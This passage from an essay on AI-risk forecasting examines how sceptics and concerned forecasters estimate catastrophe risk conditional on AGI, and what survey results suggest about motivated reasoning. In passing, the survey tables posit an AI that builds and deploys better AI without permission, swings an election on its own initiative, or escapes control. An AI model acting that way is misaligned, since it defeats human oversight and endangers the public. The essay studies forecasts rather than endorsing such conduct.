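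The way AGI came about by 2035 would also affect the risk. Suppose Grace thinks it could arrive that soon in only two ways. In four out of 100 futures, an enormous government project with strict safety controls builds it, with a 5% risk of catastrophe. In one, a private company stumbles on a breakthrough and builds it, with a 30% risk. In the other 95, there is no AGI by 2035 and private companies carry on much as they do now. If she learns that AGI has arrived, the government project is four times as likely as the company to have built it, so the risk is 10% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%). If she instead imagines something bringing AGI about, she has to consider all 100 futures. The smallest change that puts AGI into the 95 is for a company to build it, so 96 futures now have a 30% risk and four have a 5% risk, which averages to 29%.

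Both answers are consistent with Grace's original 5% and 0.5%. The 10% ceiling applies only to what she would believe on learning that AGI had arrived, because the coherence formula uses conditional probabilities. A researcher needs to know which question she answered before accusing her of a contradiction. Grammar is an imperfect guide to which question is meant, as both Eva and colleagues and Gebharter and colleagues acknowledge, so it is safer to spell out the supposition. The evidential question can be worded "Suppose you learn in 2036 that AGI exists", and the causal one "Suppose a lucky accident produces AGI in 2035, and everything before then goes as you expect".

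A sceptic who learned that AGI had arrived by 2035 would realise they had been badly wrong about AI. They might then reasonably become less confident in their other views about it, including that people could control it. This could raise their estimate of the risk given AGI by 2035, even if wishful thinking had not been lowering it.

### Mistakes people make without a motive

Supposing something often affects people less than learning it. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, asked Princeton students about the 1992 presidential election. Some watched the experimenter look up whether Bill Clinton had won or lost a swing state, then estimated the chance that he had the same result in another, averaging 64%. Students who only supposed the first state's result averaged 53%, barely above the 51% average of students who heard nothing about it. The students who learned the result were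 also more accurate.

The study had only twenty students in each group. In two similar experiments with cards, learning and supposing produced nearly the same average estimate, although people who learned were again more accurate. The researchers suggest that people may fail to imagine what they would think if they really believed the supposition. If lions turned up in your neighbourhood, you would probably revise many other beliefs, but it is hard to say in advance which ones. If Grace's estimate barely moves when she supposes AGI, she may have failed to imagine it.

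People also contradict themselves on subjects where they have no obvious stake. Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009), in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*, asked 557 people about pairs of future events, such as NASA merging with the European Space Agency by 2030 and humans walking on Mars by 2050. On average, people gave the first event in a pair a 46% chance and both events together a 43% chance. This implies that the second event is more than 90% likely if the first happens, but people asked this directly said 45%. Different people answered the different questions about each pair, so that no one would notice the connection. In two other experiments, the same people answered every question about sets of coloured shapes, and the mismatch remained.

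That mismatch is in the opposite direction from Grace's. People seem to have overestimated the chance of both events happening, which made the implied conditional probability higher than the one they stated. Grace's stated 30% is too high to be consistent with her other answers. This common error therefore doesn't explain hers, but people may make different errors with numbers as small as 0.5%. Survey researchers could check this by asking the same people about an equally unlikely event that nobody has strong feelings about.

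### How the risk depends on the date

A sceptic who supposes that AGI arrives by 2035 is assuming both that it gets built and that it comes much earlier than they expected. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) offers a rough guess that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. These numbers, which the paper calls very uncertain, imply a risk of 37% if it arrives in 2035 and 2% if it arrives in 2070. Someone who accepts them and expects AGI in 2070 would give a much higher risk estimate when supposing it arrives in 2035, but only because there would be so little time to prepare.

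Early arrival could also make AGI safer in some respects. The same paper describes the risk of a hardware overhang, in which powerful computers become so cheap that many small groups, including some with no safety staff, could afford to build a superintelligence. Some people therefore think AGI would be safer if it came soon, while only a few large companies can pay for it. Others reply that those companies could still buy far more computing power within a few years, so an early AGI might improve very quickly. A sceptic could sincerely believe either argument.

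The forecaster elifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, asked readers of an online forum how the risk varies with the date of arrival, and posted these estimates as a first answer:

| AGI arrives | Probability | Risk if it arrives then | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.8% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.4% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
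| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.1% |

The contributions add up to 50.45%, close to elifland's starting estimate of about 50% overall, so the numbers are coherent. To explain the gentle decline, elifland divides the 50% chance of success into 10% for futures where alignment is fairly easy, 20% for futures where hard technical work solves it, and 20% for futures where the technical work also needs governments or companies to slow things down. Extra time helps most with the technical work. It matters little if alignment is easy, and its effect on coordination is unclear, because a delay might bring more warning signs but might also put less careful people in the lead.

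Suppose a sceptic accepts all five conditional risks but gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving between 2025 and 2030, 4% in the 2030s, 15% between 2040 and 2060, and 80% after 2060. Their total risk is still 46%. Anyone who accepts these conditional risks must put the total at 45% or more, unless they think AGI might never arrive. The date matters much more if the question has a deadline. If any catastrophe follows soon after AGI, the risk by 2060 is 33% on the forecaster's dates and 10% on the sceptic's.

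Other people may expect a steeper decline. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) puts the same question on a forecasting website and lists a 50% risk if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28% for the 2030s, 16% for 2040 to 2059, and 15% for the rest of the century. The site doesn't label these figures as its forecasters' medians, so they are useful mainly as an illustration. Someone who held them would think the risk from AGI in the late 2020s was more than three times the risk from AGI after 2060.

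### Vague suppositions and reasonable refusals

A commenter on the forum thread asked what definition of AGI the question used. The definition matters a lot, because elifland was not confident that the first misaligned AGI would be able to cause an existential catastrophe, especially under weak definitions. Anyone who thinks AGI already exists can suppose it arrives by 2035 without changing any of their beliefs. In an exchange on *Broad timelines*, a critic objects to vague milestones, such as half of all people becoming "permanently unemployable" rather than just unemployed. A respondent concedes that these milestones are vague but says no crisp, verifiable definition would serve the same purpose.

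A respondent can also accept the supposition and picture the mildest AGI that fits it, such as a system that barely meets the definition in December 2035, is very expensive to run, and takes decades to change the economy. Conditionalization may require this reading, even if it looks like evasion. Suppose Grace's 5% consists of 4% for a system that barely qualifies and 1% for one far beyond the definition. If she learned only that AGI had arrived, she should be 80% confident that it was the weaker kind. A researcher who wants to know how dangerous she thinks the stronger kind would be has to ask about it separately.

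Some people have good reasons to refuse the question. A linguist who gives AGI a probability of exactly zero can't calculate the risk conditional on AGI, because that would mean dividing by zero, though few people should be that certain. A scientist might worry that a newspaper will report their answer as "30% chance of extinction" and leave out the condition.

Respondents also have little reason to think carefully about the answer. *Betting on conditionals* (2010) compares "if" statements with conditional bets, which are void if the condition isn't met. Grace thinks there is a 95% chance that AGI won't arrive by 2035, so she expects nobody will ever score her answer.

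When someone refuses to answer, the researcher can ask what they would need to know first. If they want a definition of AGI, the researcher can supply one and ask again. Someone who then keeps asking for clarification, but readily answers questions about alien contact, is probably avoiding the subject, though not necessarily because they want to dismiss the risk.

### A better way to ask

A survey should collect respondents' reasons before their numerical estimates. Respondents would write down what they think will determine how dangerous AI becomes, including whether people could control a system more capable than themselves. After being asked to suppose that AGI arrives by 2035, they would explain their answers again, and reviewers who don't know their estimates would judge which reasons are new.

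Written reasons also make later changes of mind easier to interpret. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a forecaster revises an earlier estimate that used probabilities for eleven claims. The forecaster says that P(doom) rose mostly because they dropped a faulty method of adjustment, which had lowered the earlier estimate by more than a factor of ten. Without that explanation, readers might attribute most of the rise to the first claim, that AGI isn't coming soon, whose probability fell from 15% to 5%.

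Respondents should then estimate the risk over the thirty years after AGI arrives, supposing it arrives in 2035, 2060 or 2090, and under at least two definitions of AGI. Using a fixed period gives a late AGI as much time to do damage as an early one. If someone's estimates are high for all three dates, their low overall estimate probably depends on doubting that AGI will arrive at all. If their estimates fall steeply as the date gets later, that person may be relying on the extra time to prepare.

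The order of the numerical questions should be random, partly because someone who has just said 5% and 0.5% may work out that 10% is the most they can say next. Random order also makes it possible to test the step Paul took, which one set of answers in a fixed order can't do. Half the respondents would estimate the conditional risk before the chance of AGI, and half would estimate it after. If the first group gave AGI a lower chance than the second, then thinking about the danger would have lowered their capability forecasts. This wouldn't prove that they wanted to dismiss the risk, since a person can also reason sensibly from an unlikely catastrophe to an unlikely AGI.

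Worried people should answer the same questions. Someone who gives AGI by 2100 a 90% chance and catastrophe a 30% chance can't coherently put the risk of catastrophe given AGI above 33%. If they say 60%, they have made the same mistake as Grace. But a person who already expects AGI by 2035 keeps all their reasons for worry when asked to suppose it, so the researcher should also ask everyone to suppose that AGI does not arrive before 2100. If a worried person's estimate hardly falls, and they mention engineered viruses or autonomous weapons for the first time, their answer deserves as much suspicion as that of a sceptic who first mentions trusting regulators when asked to suppose AGI.

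## What forecasters answered when advanced AI was assumed

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked the eleven sceptics in their follow-up project, and eleven people who were worried about AI, to estimate how worried they would be if AI reached various milestones. The two groups argued with each other for eight weeks. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a version of the study published in *Risk Analysis*.

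### Eight weeks of argument

All eleven sceptics had taken part in the 2022 tournament, where they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The organisers picked people who had explained their forecasts well and cooperated with others. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, suggested the first candidates.

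Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group, where they tried to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why AI could make this century decisive, and most attended sessions where they could question specialists from organisations such as DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

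By the end, the sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public, not to anything the sceptics had said. One sceptic raised their estimate from 0.4% to 1.1% after thinking about a period in which AI would have growing control over people without yet being clearly superior to them. Another lowered theirs from 3% to 2%, partly because they expected new restrictions on open-source research to make the technology stagnate.

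Field's explanation for low concern, that people don't know the arguments, does not fit these sceptics. At the end of the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and the sceptics' list of reasons for concern closely matched the concerned group's. Unlike Paul, the sceptics did not avoid unwelcome reading, although the organisers paid them by the hour for most of it. But people can summarise an argument accurately without having weighed it fairly. Rosenberg and colleagues themselves wonder whether something other than rational argument was at work, since so much discussion changed so little, and they cite Kunda's review of motivated reasoning.

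The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how far apart sceptics and worried people usually are. But they chose the sceptics for their low risk estimates, not for their views on AI progress. If low risk estimates usually came from doubting that AI will become very capable, most of the eleven sceptics should have doubted it.

### A milestone that both groups expected

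In a survey towards the end of the project, participants divided their probability among eleven possible outcomes by 2100, one of which was that nobody develops "powerful AI". This meant AI that a panel of economists judges to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median probability that nobody develops it was 10% among the sceptics and 12% in the concerned group, which gives the figures of 90% and 88% for powerful AI being developed.

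Doubt about this milestone therefore can't explain why the sceptics were less worried. If all the risk each group estimated comes from futures with powerful AI, the risk given powerful AI is about 0.13% for the sceptics and about 23% for the concerned group.

Dividing the median risk by the median capability forecast may not give the median conditional risk. Suppose three people give powerful AI 90%, 90% and 10%, and give catastrophe 0.1%, 2% and 0.1%. Dividing the medians gives 0.11%. But the three people's conditional risks are 0.11%, 2.2% and 1%, so the true median is 1%, nine times as high. A rougher comparison avoids this problem. At least half of the sceptics who answered gave powerful AI 90% or more, and no sceptic finished the project with a risk estimate above 2%, so at least half of those who answered must have put the conditional risk at about 2% or less. At least half of the concerned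 group put the total risk at 20% or more, and if weaker AI is harmless, their conditional risk must also have been at least 20%.

| Outcome by 2100 (medians) | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI deliberately causes extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 0.01% | 3% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI halves the population, but humanity survives | 1% | 5% |
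| Widespread misery, mainly because people misuse AI | 4% | 2% |
| Widespread misery, mainly without human intent | 2.5% | 1% |
| AI in wide use, life about as good as now or somewhat better | 25.5% | 10% |
| AI in wide use, life extremely good | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI exists but is not in wide use | 20.4% | 4% |
| No powerful AI | 10% | 12% |

The rows about people's lives refer to life satisfaction in the median country, which was 5.7 out of 10 at the time. "Misery" means below 4, "extremely good" means above 8, and the row between them covers 4 to 8.

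The sceptics gave an extremely good outcome about a third of the probability that the concerned group gave it, and they thought misery more likely. Someone who mainly wanted to feel safe would have little reason to be so pessimistic about the benefits. The answers look more like those of people who expect AI to change the world less, for good or ill. However, Paul's wish to seem level-headed could produce the same pattern, because predicting paradise sounds as extravagant as predicting extinction.

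The sceptics also made arguments that someone trying to dismiss the risk would probably avoid. One argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity call for the same policies, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". A sceptic who believes this has little reason to give a low estimate as a way of avoiding regulation.

### Supposing that something specific happens

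Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants how likely particular events were, and how likely an existential catastrophe by 2100 would be if that event happened. Every event in this table had a deadline of 2030 except the growth event, which had a deadline of 2070.

| Event | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
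| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without a bug | 70% | 0.12% | 65% | 25% |
| AI writes better AI and deploys it, without asking | 2% | 0.21% | 10% | 30% |
| World output jumps by more than 15% in a year | 2% | 0.50% | 43% | 26% |
| AI swings an election on its own initiative | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2% | 20% |
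| AI causes a disaster, then a much bigger one | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% | 30% | 28% |

Assuming more capable AI made little difference to the sceptics' risk estimates. Their median estimate of the risk of catastrophe only doubled when they assumed that an AI had improved its own software and released the result without permission, which would be a great advance in capability as well as an act of disobedience. A much larger increase would have been coherent, since someone who gives catastrophe a 0.10% chance and this event a 2% chance can put the risk as high as 5% if the event happens. If the sceptics' estimates had been low because they thought such an AI unlikely, their answers should have been close to that maximum. The sceptics also thought the mathematics and coding milestones slightly more likely than the concerned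 group did, so they were not pessimistic about every AI capability.

Assuming that AI had caused harm raised the sceptics' risk estimates more than assuming that it had become more capable. Their median risk estimate rose at least tenfold when they supposed that AI had swung an election or caused two disasters. Rosenberg and colleagues think that the sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see AI do something dangerous. These sceptics said in advance which demonstrations would change their minds and by how much, so they would find it harder to dismiss one later. Without such a commitment, asking for a demonstration can be a way to postpone worrying indefinitely.

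Both groups trusted their own side. The sceptics' median would rise to 1% if superforecasters became worried. If three of five leading alignment researchers halved their own risk estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, but the sceptics' would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were mostly not just conforming, but treating a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign that important evidence had come out. This is reasonable if each group chose the right people to trust, but if participants trusted people because they agreed with them, the same answers would be a sign of bias, equally on both sides.

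### Why growth is a poor stand-in for capability

The sceptics' risk estimates changed more when they assumed a burst of economic growth than when they assumed any of the three technical advances in the table. Their median rose fivefold, to 0.50%, while the concerned group's stayed at about 26%. At first sight, the two groups disagree somewhat less when both assume that AI transforms the economy.

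But the question counted only output from AI that humans control. One concerned participant therefore put the risk at 1% with such growth and about 20% without it, reasoning that people who could control AI that powerful would probably keep control of its successors. Another gave 60% with the growth and 14% without it, because AI that useful would have a lot in common with AI that could destroy the world. Of the 22 participants, ten thought the growth would be a bad sign, eight thought it would be a good sign, and four thought it would make no difference.

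To test how much the disagreement about growth contributes to the disagreement about risk, we can treat the medians as the forecasts of two people, a sceptic and a concerned person. If the sceptic raised the chance of such growth from 2% to 43% and changed nothing else, their risk estimate would rise from 0.11% to 0.27%. If the concerned person lowered the chance from 43% to 2%, theirs would fall from 22.4% to 19.9%. Their risk estimates differ by more than 22 percentage points, so the disagreement about growth accounts for somewhere between 1% and 11% of the gap.

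Across the 22 individuals, growth forecasts and risk estimates had a correlation of 0.72. The tournament posts lacked a figure of this kind. However, the correlation may reflect only the difference between the two groups, because every sceptic put the chance of growth at 11.2% or less and every concerned participant put it at 15% or more.

### How much the conditional answers can bear

Participants spent about ten minutes on most of these questions, including the one about AI improving itself. They spent about an hour on the growth question and on the version of the disaster question in the table. They had also answered a ten-minute version of the disaster question, and their answers changed by a worrying amount when they had more time. The concerned group's median for the risk after two disasters fell from 37% to 17%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.32% to 1.3%. One concerned participant put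 the risk after such disasters at 90% and another at 6%.

The project also gives an example of people reacting more strongly to a real event than to an imagined one. Concerned participants often expected their estimates to change little if governments adopted particular AI policies. But when politicians began to take AI more seriously that spring, some of the same group revised their estimates substantially. One lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. The sceptics might likewise react more to a real self-improving AI than their 0.21% suggests.

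Rosenberg and colleagues checked 647 sets of answers for coherence and asked people to fix any contradictions. They then discarded six sets that were still incoherent and seven that implied something wildly implausible. The small number of failures suggests that participants took care. But the contradictions people made before correcting their answers would have been a useful clue to motive. Grace's stated conditional risk, for example, was three times what her other answers allowed. The published figures don't show how many people started with a contradiction like hers.

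### How the choice of milestone changes the verdict

The groups disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, defined as AI having at least as much power over humans as humans have over other species. The median answer was 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never", and 2045 in the concerned group.

Rosenberg and colleagues collected the sceptics' reasons from their written explanations and three follow-up calls. Some sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that AI still couldn't do, as has happened with self-driving cars. Others thought robots would improve much more slowly than software, that AI would run short of useful training data, or that people would choose not to deploy it. A forecaster could hold any of these views and still give powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100.

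A date of 2450 doesn't tell us what chance a sceptic would give to AI displacing humans by 2100. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 12%. Suppose that the concerned group would say 80%, and that only AI that had displaced humans, or was about to, could cause the catastrophe. We can then compare three possible meanings of "capability", using the final risk estimates of 0.12% and 20%:

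| What the capability is | Sceptics: chance by 2100 | Concerned: chance by 2100 | Sceptics: implied conditional risk | Concerned: implied conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | 90% | 88% | 0.13% | 23% |
| Powerful AI in wide use | 70% | 84% | 0.17% | 24% |
| AI that displaces humans (assumed figures) | 12% | 80% | 1% | 25% |

In the first row, capability explains none of the difference in risk. In the last row, the concerned group considers the capability nearly seven times as likely and about 25 times as dangerous, so capability explains a substantial part of the difference. If a sceptic put the chance of displacement by 2100 at only 0.5%, capability would explain almost all of it.

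We could go further and define the capability as an AI that can kill everyone, wants to, and has escaped control. Everyone's conditional risk would then be close to 100%, and people would disagree only about whether that AI will exist. Every sceptic would be a Nora by definition. A milestone as weak as a chatbot that can pass a school exam has the opposite effect, because everyone agrees that it has arrived and can disagree only about the danger.

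So someone can make sceptics look coherent by choosing a strong milestone, or evasive by choosing a weak one. A fairer method is to ask each sceptic to describe the weakest AI that would seriously alarm them, and only then ask when they expect it. A 90% forecast and a 0.12% risk would be hard to reconcile if they described AI that outperforms people at nearly all office work, but easy to reconcile if they described AI with factories, robots and an army.

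### The case for a coherent belief in slow change

The thousand-year question, which covered mass death and misery as well as extinction, also asked when the first severe harm would come.

| When the first severe harm occurs (medians) | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in the thousand years | 70% | 60% |

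(The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each row is a separate median.)

The concerned group expected the danger to come in this century or hardly at all. The sceptics spread it over the whole period, and thought disaster more likely in the 22nd century than in the rest of the 21st. Somebody who thinks that institutions, factories and habits change slowly would answer this way, and would also give low probabilities to explosive growth and to an extremely good life by 2100. That one belief therefore explains most of the sceptics' answers, including those that had nothing to do with danger. A wish to dismiss the risk explains fewer of them, and is hard to reconcile with a 30% chance of severe harm. However, worrying about the year 2700 demands very little of a person now, so a motive that concerned only the present might not have affected their long-term answers.

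The sceptics' belief in slow change doesn't explain all of their confidence about this century. They gave severe harm before 2100 a 7.6% chance but an existential catastrophe only 0.12%, a difference that depends on how bad things could get. Many of them stressed how hard it would be to kill everybody. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%. The concerned group's estimate was therefore about 32 times the sceptics', compared with more than 160 times for an existential catastrophe. Forecasters had already made the argument about remote survivors in the 2022 tournament, so the sceptics did not invent it to get around an awkward hypothetical.

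The concerned group had a general picture of the world too. They pointed out that humans had wiped out large animals on most continents after arriving there, and expected a more intelligent species to do the same to us. One of them said that sceptics list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply the probabilities, while worried people multiply the probabilities of everything that must go right for humanity to survive. The choice of list largely determines the answer before anyone has estimated a probability. Both calculations can be coherent, and either could be a rationalisation.

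### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives newer conditional estimates from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. A catastrophe was defined, as in the 2022 tournament, as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

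| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These experts connected capability with risk. Forecasters of both outlooks said the main reason was that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The experts also seem to have raised their estimates for AI specifically. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%, which implies a total of roughly 7%. The risk from other causes is therefore about 5% in both scenarios, although this calculation again mixes medians.

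If two people accept the median expert's conditional estimates, disagreement about the speed of AI progress can make their risk estimates differ by at most 8 percentage points, or a factor of five. They would differ that much only if one were certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and the AI experts put it at 12%, close to the two estimates in the table. Speed could explain that gap only if the superforecasters had been almost certain of slow progress and the experts almost certain of rapid progress, but their AGI forecasts were not nearly that far apart.

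The panel also estimated the probability of a much smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this 70%, the median expert 62%, and the median member of the public 35%. So superforecasters as a group are willing to predict that AI will do harm, and if wishful thinking lowers their estimates, it does so only for the largest catastrophes.

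### Criticism of the scenarios

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, criticises the scenarios in the panel's first survey. In the slow scenario, by the end of 2030 AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, make three-minute songs as good as a major label's, and run household robots that could load a dishwasher. The critic thought this was nearly AGI. Respondents had to choose the closest of three scenarios, none of which described stagnation, and the critic worried that the wording would make rapid progress seem normal.

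One of the survey's authors replied that "best matching" covers futures slower than the slow scenario, and that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached that scenario. If experts can't agree whether a scenario describes the present or something close to AGI, two of them can assume the same scenario and imagine very different capabilities.

The 2026 survey describes its slow scenario in similar terms, as a world in which AI is a capable assistant. If the details are also similar, 2% is the risk with moderately advanced AI in 2030, not the risk without it. AI progress could also speed up after 2030 in that scenario, and there would still be 70 years in which a catastrophe could happen. Both points suggest that the experts would see a bigger difference in risk between rapid progress and no further progress than the fivefold difference in the table. But people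 who see a slow and a rapid scenario side by side may feel they ought to give different answers, which would exaggerate the effect.

The critic also noticed that the first survey had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not how probable each scenario was. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. An expert could be sure that 23% of a divided panel would choose rapid progress without thinking it had a 23% chance of happening, so multiplying that figure by a conditional risk doesn't give experts' overall risk estimate. The institute corrected its report in December 2025.

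The critic also cites an earlier survey by the institute, in which the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The survey's author replied that this was a problem with measuring low probabilities, not with wording in general. Superforecasters have more practice with small numbers, but they can still find them difficult. One sceptic in the 2023 project described arguing with themselves about "the appropriate number of zeroes to the right of the decimal point". The difference between 0.10% and 0.21% may therefore not mean very much, though the difference between 0.1% and 20% is too large to explain this way.

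### A risk that rose when capability did

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* covers a narrower danger. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then supposed that large language models had reached certain abilities by early 2026.

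The median expert's initial risk estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. For these estimates to be coherent, the chance of AI reaching that level in time can be at most 20%, and most participants expected it only after 2030. Their low initial estimate therefore depended partly on a capability forecast, just as Nora's does. That forecast was wrong, since OpenAI's o3 model had matched a group of top virologists on the test by April 2025.

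The generalist forecasters gave similar answers. They had much the same background as the 2023 sceptics, though they were not necessarily the same people, and they raised a risk estimate about fivefold when they assumed a more capable AI. This increase fits the view that superforecasters want concrete evidence before they worry, because epidemics have happened many times and the steps from a virologist's skills to an outbreak are fairly clear, whereas nobody has seen an AI cause an extinction. The increase fits less well with a general wish to dismiss the dangers of AI, although such a wish might have little effect on a risk that people find easier to face.

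The study also shows how much risk estimates depend on people's other assumptions. When the experts supposed that AI let half of non-experts make live influenza virus, their median risk estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also supposed that AI companies had protected their models against misuse and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers. The safeguards removed about nine tenths of the added risk. Two people who agree about both the capability and the biology could therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of three because only one of them assumes the safeguards. If a survey asks them to suppose only the capability, that difference will look like a disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

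## How risk estimates moved when AI advanced faster than expected

In the biorisk study, the median expert estimated the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists. AI later did so. An expert who had given those two answers should then have moved to about 1.5%, unless something else had changed their view of the risk. AI has beaten forecasts many times since 2022, so it should be possible to check whether people who had to raise their capability forecasts also raised their risk estimates.

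### Welcome and unwelcome news

Paul's habit of accepting AI's failures and questioning its successes is an example of asymmetric updating, which means changing an estimate more in response to welcome news than to equally informative unwelcome news. Suppose he gives AGI a 10% chance, then reads about a failure that should divide the odds by three and a success that should triple them. He should end up back at 10%, but if he raises the odds by only 50% after the success, he ends up at about 5%. After three such pairs of stories he is just above 1%, much more confident that AGI won't arrive even though the news was evenly balanced.

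In 2011, the economists David Eil and Justin Rao looked for this pattern in how people respond to news about themselves. Participants took an IQ test, and other people rated their attractiveness. Participants then estimated their rank in a group of ten and learned several times whether they ranked above or below another randomly chosen member. They revised their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule requires after good news, but their revisions after bad news were more erratic and depended less on how informative the news was.

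In the same year, the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and her colleagues asked people how likely they were to suffer misfortunes such as cancer or a burglary. They then told participants the average person's risk and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the average was below their own estimate than when it was above it.

In 2016, Punit Shah and colleagues, including Hahn and Harris, argued that this second result was a statistical illusion. Suppose a woman puts her risk of a disease at 30%, because she thinks the average is 40% and nobody in her family has had it. She then learns that the average is 35%. The original researchers would class this as bad news, since 35% is more than 30%, but it is good news for her, because the disease is rarer than she thought. If she sensibly lowers her estimate, she will appear to have ignored bad news. Shah and colleagues simulated people who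 followed Bayes' rule perfectly and showed that they would look optimistic by this method. They also ran five experiments and found no asymmetry once they compared people with the Bayesian standard. Sharot's group replied with further tests and said the bias survived them, and the dispute continues.

The objection applies to AI as well. A sceptic who expected AI to score even higher than it did on a hard test has learned that AI is progressing more slowly than they thought, even if the score was a record. We need to know what people predicted to tell which way they should have moved.

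### How to compare two sides fairly

A study of sceptics and worried people would also need evidence that doesn't favour either side. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) were unusually careful about this in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*. These psychologists had published conflicting work on whether conservatives change their minds less than liberals, whether extremists do so less than moderates, or whether all political groups are about equally stubborn. Together they listed 44 measures of rigidity and dropped any that one of them considered flawed. The only measure left was how far people change their views when they see evidence.

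They then tried out statements and sources on about 2,000 Americans. They chose statements in matching pairs, such as "the national economy does better under Democratic presidents" and "state economies do better under Republican governors". They attributed the evidence to universities that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally. A colleague who had not taken a side in the dispute or helped design the study analysed the data.

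In two studies with a total of 6,181 participants, people rated a statement's accuracy from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting it, and rated it again. Conservatives changed their ratings by an average of 17.7 points in the first study and 12.8 in the second, compared with 20.4 and 14.7 for liberals. People with more extreme politics also changed their ratings slightly less than moderates. Individuals differed from each other much more than these groups did, and Bowes and colleagues warn against broad claims about ideology and belief updating.

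Sceptics and worried researchers could design an AI version together. They would need pairs of results from a source both sides trust, one in which AI did better than expected and one in which it did worse. Because of Little's equivalence result, a difference in how far the two sides moved would not by itself show a motive. A study of a few hundred AI experts would also probably miss the differences if they are as small as those between liberals and conservatives.

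### How much the risk should rise

Suppose Nora sees a robot learn to run a strange warehouse in two days, oranges included, and raises her forecast of AGI by 2050 from 10% to 40%. She still thinks that AGI would cause a catastrophe one time in ten and that weaker AI is harmless. Her risk estimate should go up from 1% to 4%. The rule for two people who differ only about AGI also applies to one person before and after the news:

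rise in P(R) = rise in P(C) × [P(R|C) − P(R|not C)]

This assumes the news changes only her view of whether AGI is coming. If it also makes her think AGI is likely to arrive before anyone has learned to control it, her conditional risk estimate should rise too, and her total estimate should rise by more.

When people who think AGI would be fairly safe become more confident that it will arrive, their risk estimates can rise too little to notice. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave AGI by 2100 a 74.8% chance and an AI catastrophe a 2.13% chance. If all that risk came from AGI, they saw about a 2.8% chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived. If they had become 95% sure of AGI, their overall risk estimate should have risen only to 2.7%. Because people round their answers in surveys, a change from 2% to 3% would be no more remarkable than an answer of 2% both times. So a flat risk estimate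 is suspicious only in people who had said that AGI would be dangerous.

### Revisions that cancel out

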